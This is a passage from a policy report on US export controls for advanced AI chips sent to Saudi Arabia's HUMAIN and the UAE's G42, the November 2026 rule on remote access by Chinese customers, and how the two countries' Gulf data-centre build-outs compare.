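G42 received the same authorisation as HUMAIN in November 2025. BIS then gave the UAE much better terms in a final rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which took effect on 10 July 2026. The rule moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5.

Moving to A:5 would normally end the licence requirement for chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and then exempted a list of buyers:

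- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies in the UAE still need a licence, or can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide on an application within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed AI investor in Abu Dhabi.

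G42 and Core42 are on the list only temporarily. They must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again, and their approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 has held talks on selling a majority stake, which might help it become a US company.

BIS justified the upgrade mostly on military grounds. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, a US military operation. It also noted that the UAE had reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres. In the final rule, BIS added that the UAE has its own export controls and that BIS keeps an export control officer there.

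Saudi Arabia has no such list. The difference affects American companies as well as HUMAIN, because Amazon, Google, Oracle and xAI all have projects in the kingdom. They can bring advanced chips into the UAE without a licence, but apparently not into Saudi Arabia. This gives companies a practical reason to choose Abu Dhabi for their next Gulf data centre.

### The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers

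Until late 2026, US export controls limited who could buy chips but put hardly any limits on who could rent them. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still legally rent them in Malaysia.

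BIS closed most of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule and restores the licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in the text of the regulations. Restoring the text changes little for Saudi Arabia, because BIS had never stopped enforcing the requirement there.

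BIS also began requiring licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". American companies in these five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports, but this exemption does not cover Saudi Arabia.

The main new control is on data centres. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. An operator that has already received chips for local customers must also get a licence before using them to provide significant computing power to a Chinese customer.

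"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, in one data centre or in several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by the approximate TPP of each chip gives the following limits:

| GPU | TPP per GPU | GPUs that reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 330 |
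| Nvidia B300, used in the GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Two hundred B300s are less than 1% of the chips HUMAIN has permission to buy. They fill fewer than three of Nvidia's standard 72-GPU racks and use about half a megawatt, based on the 2.3 kilowatts per Blackwell GPU implied by HUMAIN's October plan. The limit will allow fewer chips with each new generation, unless BIS raises it.

A Saudi operator could therefore rent 150 B300s to a Chinese start-up without a licence. If it rented another 60 to a second Chinese company, it would probably need one, because the limit applies to "aggregate" performance and a cautious operator would add the two rentals together. An operator that was over the limit before the rule came out has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommendation systems, so a Chinese shopping app could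 use Saudi chips to rank products but not to train a large language model.

The rule also requires operators to find out who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. This matters to HUMAIN because nearly all its customers are abroad, according to Amin. The large customers it has named, such as xAI and Luma AI, are American, and if that is typical, the rule will add little more than paperwork. It is a bigger problem for any Saudi company that hoped to sell data-centre capacity to Chinese customers. HUMAIN's licence conditions may already forbid Chinese customers, but outsiders can't tell.

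Nvidia had begun to restrict such rentals itself. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that it was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners. Under that quota, a data centre with 10,000 B300s could presumably have rented up to 4,900 to Chinese companies, but the government's rule now limits it to 200. Nvidia has since warned customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

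The UAE's exemption doesn't protect G42 from the control BIS introduced in November. That control depends on how someone uses a chip, and BIS wrote in July that being on the approved list does not override restrictions of this kind.

### The case for selling and the case against

Supporters of the sales think that the Gulf will build large data centres in any case and that the United States should make sure they run on American technology. Mohammed Soliman made this case in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. He describes a "compute marathon" in which the United States stays ahead of China partly by adding capacity in friendly countries. American cloud companies could serve Asia and Africa from the Gulf, and other developing countries could follow the same model instead of buying from China.

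Supporters also argue that a sale gives Washington leverage, because a buyer that wants the next generation of chips has a reason to obey the conditions on the current ones. Soliman calls the 35,000 chips "modest" next to the roughly 500,000 needed for a gigawatt, so the United States can see how HUMAIN behaves before it approves more.

Critics answer that Saudi Arabia has not chosen between the United States and China. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and an Aramco venture fund invested in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, in 2024. Aramco now owns 49% of HUMAIN, so a company with a financial interest in Chinese AI has a large stake in the chip buyer. None of this shows that HUMAIN has given China access to anything.

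They also worry about chips or computing power reaching China through a third country. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that many American lawmakers consider the controls too weak. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, and the House has passed his bill to control that access. Senators have proposed tracking chips after sale and letting Congress review licences for China.

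Another objection, which applies even if no chip reaches China, is that the best AI chips are scarce, so each one sent to Riyadh is one an American company can't install at home. A foreign government would also control some of the world's most valuable computing power and could use it as leverage. Soliman counts Gulf data centres as an addition to American capacity, but that is right only if Washington keeps some say over how their owners use them. The UAE's investment promise and the requirement that G42 become American look like attempts to meet this objection, and Saudi Arabia's public terms contain nothing as specific.

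### Whether the conditions can be verified

The two sides disagree most about enforcement. If BIS can check what HUMAIN does with its chips, the critics have much less reason to fear diversion.

Nobody has published the Saudi conditions, so outsiders can't assess them. Soliman, who favours the sales, calls the requirement a "vague mandate" and wants the details made public, including the rules on physical security, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries. There is no public evidence that chips have leaked from HUMAIN. BIS left Saudi Arabia off its November list of countries with a high risk of diversion, but this is a weak endorsement, since the kingdom already needed licences.

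More than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite US export restrictions, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate relayed by AIAIAI.FYI. At 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, that is about 19 times the power that HUMAIN's 35,000 chips would need.

The best-documented suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and US agents inspected its sites with the Singapore police. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

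American officials found the suspected problem only after Megaspeed had received its chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Good inspections are of limited use if the government hesitates to act on the findings, and it might hesitate with Saudi Arabia too, because the kingdom is a major investor in the United States and a major buyer of American weapons.

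HUMAIN should be easier to supervise than Megaspeed. It is a single state-owned company with a few large sites, it wants to list its shares in New York, and it needs many more licences. Inspectors can count its chips, but it is harder to find out who is using them remotely and who owns those users. Until November 2026, the general rules did not require a licence for remote use.

### Whether a refusal would help China

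The supporters' case also depends on whether Saudi Arabia would buy from Huawei if the United States refused to sell it chips. If it did, the United States would lose sales and influence and gain little security.

So far the kingdom has preferred to wait for American chips. SDAIA's 2024 Nvidia order depended on US approval, and HUMAIN waited six months for its first authorisation. There seems to be no public sign that either placed a large order with Huawei in the meantime. But both had reason to expect approval, so it is unclear how they would react to a permanent refusal.

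A Saudi company that built a data centre around Huawei's Ascend AI chips might also lose access to chips from Nvidia and AMD. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls (Fortune, 2025).

China probably could not supply the Gulf on the scale HUMAIN wants. Chinese companies are still trying to get Nvidia chips, and Downing put the black-market price of a B300 rack at $2.8 million. Few buyers would pay that much for smuggled chips if Huawei could meet demand in China with comparable ones.

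For now, Washington could probably delay or limit sales without losing Saudi Arabia to Huawei. That weakens the argument for selling quickly and lets the United States demand strict conditions when it does sell. This advantage will shrink as Chinese chips improve. Washington could also license chips mainly to American companies operating in the kingdom, an approach its exemptions elsewhere already favour. Saudi Arabia would still get data centres, but HUMAIN would own less of the computing power inside them.

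## How Saudi Arabia compares with the UAE

Compared with Saudi Arabia, the UAE has better access to American chips, a bigger foreign customer and larger investments in foreign AI companies. But the two countries have roughly the same data centre capacity in operation. As of 5 December 2026, it was still unconfirmed whether either country's first big AI sites had opened.

### How Abu Dhabi divides the work

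Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, founded G42 in 2018. The company runs data centres and cloud services, develops language models and builds applications. It had ties to Chinese companies until late 2023, when it decided to focus on American partners, as Alexander (2026) explained in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*. G42 removed Huawei equipment from its data centres and sold its holdings in Chinese companies such as ByteDance. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Its other shareholders include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to 界面's *阿布扎比AI企业G42据悉考虑融资数十亿美元* (2026).

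AI soon required more capital than G42 could supply, so G42 and Mubadala set up MGX, an investment company that aims for a portfolio of $100 billion. HUMAIN builds data centres and develops models, as G42 does, and also buys shares in foreign AI companies, as MGX does. Its majority owner, PIF, is in roughly the same position as Mubadala. The UAE doesn't fully separate the roles of G42 and MGX, because they jointly own Khazna, which operates most of the country's data centres.

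The split probably helps Abu Dhabi raise money. In July 2026 MGX raised $49 billion for one of the largest AI funds ever, as Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Investors in that fund don't have to buy into G42. HUMAIN has so far paid for construction and start-up investments mostly with state money, though it plans a separate fund for each. HUMAIN's advantage is that it can offer start-ups both capital and computing power in a single deal.

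### The Abu Dhabi campus

During Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, named after OpenAI's data-centre venture in the United States. G42's partners on the project are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised 200 megawatts in 2026. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites.

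Published costs for the first gigawatt vary widely. *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release carried by IT Business Net, gives a cost of up to $10 billion, while Reuters reported $30 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's data centre directory, estimates $37.9 billion. At the cost per megawatt of HUMAIN's Al-Saad tender, the lowest figure would cover little more than the buildings.

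The other 4 gigawatts have no announced customers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*, a G42 executive said in October 2025 that the company was "in deep discussions" about this capacity with American companies that run very large cloud data centres.

The date for the first 200 megawatts has slipped slightly. In December 2025, according to The National (2025), Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, expected them in the third quarter of 2026. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the date as "before the end of this year", and in September Khazna promised the fourth quarter. Epoch AI's entry, updated on 18 November, lists zero capacity running and projects 200 megawatts for December and the full gigawatt for January 2028. But its latest satellite image is a year old, so the zero is weak evidence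 of how much is running now.

### The two countries on the same measures

| Measure | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres in operation | 467 MW, early 2026 | About 550 MW, rough estimate |
| Main AI sites finished or in progress | Up to 350 MW (HUMAIN) | 200 MW (Abu Dhabi campus) |
| Largest foreign AI customers | Luma AI, 100 MW contracted; xAI, 500 MW under a framework agreement | OpenAI, 1 GW planned |
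| Electricity | Solar at 1.1 US cents per kWh | No comparable price found |
| Main language models | ALLaM | Jais, Falcon, NANDA |
| Foreign AI investments | $3 billion in xAI, lead investor in Luma AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others; $49 billion fund |

The UAE estimate of about 550 megawatts multiplies Alvarez & Marsal's figure of about 50 watts of capacity per inhabitant by a population of about 11 million. This is consistent with the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimate that Emirati data centres consumed about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average draw of 340 megawatts, because data centres rarely run at full load. On this estimate, the UAE has much more capacity per person than Saudi Arabia but only slightly more in total.

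HUMAIN may have more capacity in progress than G42, although spread over several sites. SDAIA's 480-megawatt government data centre, Hexagon, would add to the Saudi total. Both countries' largest projects are at an early stage. Epoch AI saw no clear sign in November 2025 that G42 had started more than two buildings. HUMAIN chose a contractor for the roads and utilities of its 6-gigawatt campus only in September 2026, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026).

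The UAE has a clearer advantage in customers. OpenAI is a partner in the first gigawatt and the expected user of its chips, whereas HUMAIN's largest contracted customer, Luma AI, is a start-up. OpenAI has withdrawn from other Stargate sites abroad, and the Abu Dhabi campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. But OpenAI still seems committed to Abu Dhabi. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that it signed new agreements there on energy, investment and public services. Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing joining its next financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

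Saudi Arabia has some of the world's cheapest new electricity. In October 2025 the state power buyer awarded a solar project at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour and a wind project at 1.3 cents, a record low for wind, according to Alexander. These are prices at the power plant, but a data centre also has to pay for the grid and for power at night. Abu Dhabi is building a 5.2-gigawatt solar plant with a very large battery, mainly to supply data centres around the clock, and expects to finish it in 2027.

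A small difference in electricity prices would matter little. One megawatt running all year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, so saving one cent per kilowatt-hour is worth about $88,000 a year. The HUMAIN contracts imply that building one megawatt of capacity and filling it with chips costs about $21.7 million, so the annual saving is about 0.4% of that cost.

Power supply is a bigger constraint, especially for the UAE. IT Business Net calculates that the completed 5-gigawatt campus, running at full capacity, would use about 52 terawatt-hours a year, or 30% of the UAE's electricity demand in 2025. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) put the share at a quarter. Saudi Arabia has a much larger electricity system, so it could absorb a campus of that size more easily.

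Abu Dhabi has released a wider range of models than Saudi Arabia, where HUMAIN has concentrated on ALLaM. G42 helped develop Jais, an Arabic and English model released in 2023, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, makes the Falcon family. G42 also has NANDA, which it describes as the largest language model tailored to Hindi speakers. The number of models is a poor guide to their quality, and the tests of ALLaM 34B described earlier did not compare it with Emirati models.

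### Investments in foreign AI companies

MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024 at a $157 billion valuation. By early 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $830 billion, according to Alexander. MGX has also invested in Anthropic, joined the consortium that bought the American operator Aligned Data Centers, and taken a 15% stake in TikTok's American business. In 2026 it was considering a multi-billion-dollar deal for another data center operator, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX weighs multi-billion deal for data centre operator DayOne*. MGX doesn't publish the size of its individual holdings, so outsiders can't calculate the total.

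HUMAIN's largest known investment was in January 2026, when it paid $3 billion for 1.2% of xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Abu Dhabi had invested in xAI in November 2024 at a fifth of that valuation. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, also for $250 billion, so HUMAIN made no immediate gain. The deal was reportedly a share exchange that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion. HUMAIN's stake would then have become about 0.24% of the combined company, too little to give it much influence over where Musk builds data centres. HUMAIN does not appear to have published its current holding.

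In November 2025 HUMAIN also led a $900 million financing round in Luma AI, which valued the Californian company at $4 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi’s Humain Backs AI Video Startup Luma at $4 Billion Value* (2025). Luma later said that HUMAIN's first Nvidia shipments would let it move some of its computing to Saudi Arabia. The 100 megawatts Luma has contracted from HUMAIN would cost about $2.2 billion to build and equip, more than half of Luma's valuation in that round. If Luma struggles, HUMAIN could therefore lose money on both its investment and the data centre capacity it supplies.

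The planned $10 billion venture fund would repeat this approach on a larger scale by requiring companies to use Saudi data centres or hire in the kingdom. Amin has said the fund could exceed $10 billion and launch by the end of 2026 (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). MGX does not appear to impose a general condition of this kind. HUMAIN's condition should bring in some customers, but the most sought-after AI companies may refuse it because they can raise money elsewhere.

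### What the Iran war changed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit Amazon sites in Bahrain with missiles, and satellite images showed damage to two. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Fattah and colleagues describe strikes only in the UAE and Bahrain, so Saudi Arabia's data centres may have escaped direct damage.

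Iran has also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the supposed site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed people, reported that the UAE is redesigning the project. The first phase would stay where it is, with added protection, and the rest would probably be spread across the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" but that it kept the details under review.

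Some of this protection is fairly cheap. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, estimated that walls and server protection add 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre. Air defences and underground construction would presumably cost much more, and several smaller sites would each need their own power connection.

Investors have reacted differently. Pure Data Centre Group paused investment decisions in the Middle East, according to The Next Web. Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred, while some international ones were waiting. DGA Group's *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers tested* (2026) predicted in March that American-led investment would hold up in the long term. Amazon's and Microsoft's plans for Saudi Arabia support that view so far. Amazon expanded its agreement with HUMAIN during the war, and Microsoft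 said its Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November 2026.

HUMAIN told Bloomberg in September that its timetable was on track despite the war. That is easier to defend for its 2030 target, which nobody can check yet, than for its first sites in Riyadh and Dammam. Informa Connect's *Middle East data centers* (2026) still listed those sites in June as due in the second quarter. HUMAIN has kept signing contracts and ordering chips, but it does not appear to have announced that either site has opened. The war may not have caused the delay, because HUMAIN received its first Nvidia chips only in December 2025. But Gulf Construction's *Cables & Data Centres* reported that wartime supply problems were lengthening construction and raising costs across the region, and HUMAIN is unlikely to have avoided them entirely.

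### Whether the UAE's lead will last

The case for a lasting Emirati lead depends mostly on Washington. No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has the UAE's export status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). The Commerce Department attributed that status partly to Emirati support for the war, so the war helped the campus get chips while also putting it at risk. If OpenAI fills the campus's first gigawatt of capacity, other American companies will have a working example to follow. But G42's exemption is due to expire in April 2027, and the UAE has to redesign most of its campus while Saudi Arabia builds.

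Supporters of the Saudi case expect land, energy and domestic demand to matter more over time. Soliman called energy the kingdom's "unique comparative advantage" in 2025, and PIF's governor, Yasir al-Rumayyan, made a similar argument at HUMAIN's launch. The war has strengthened the argument about land, because Saudi Arabia has more room to spread out its data centres, and Oxagon, on the Red Sea, is much farther from Iran than Abu Dhabi. The argument about domestic demand is weaker for now. Saudi Arabia has about three times the UAE's population, but according to Amin, nearly all of HUMAIN's customers are abroad.

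Others see the two countries more as parallel clients of Washington than as rivals. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argued that the United States made investment in Gulf data centres a "loyalty test" and then also used them for military purposes, which turned them into targets. Mohammed Soliman, who is much more favourable to the partnership, also thinks that access to American technology shapes both G42 and HUMAIN. He told Fortune that they keep their access to chips through outside capital and "a possible American majority".

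G42's search for shareholders supports him. In July, البيان's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. By September, its executives had held preliminary talks with American companies about a majority stake. G42 also wants to raise billions of dollars, so access to chips may not be its only motive. But it could raise money by selling a minority stake, and selling control makes more sense if it aims to qualify as an American company.

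Soliman said HUMAIN "is doing the same thing", but so far it hasn't gone nearly as far. It has a joint venture with AMD and Cisco, wants foreign money for its data-centre fund and plans to list in New York. None of these would give Americans control of the parent company. The one large sale of HUMAIN shares, to the state oil company Aramco in November 2026, two months after Soliman spoke, raised cash but left PIF and Aramco as the only owners.

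Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both clients of Washington, but they compete for the same scarce chips and many of the same American customers. Alexander found no sign of a joint Gulf programme for AI. Still, a licence for one country doesn't automatically come at the other's expense, as the simultaneous approvals of November 2025 showed.
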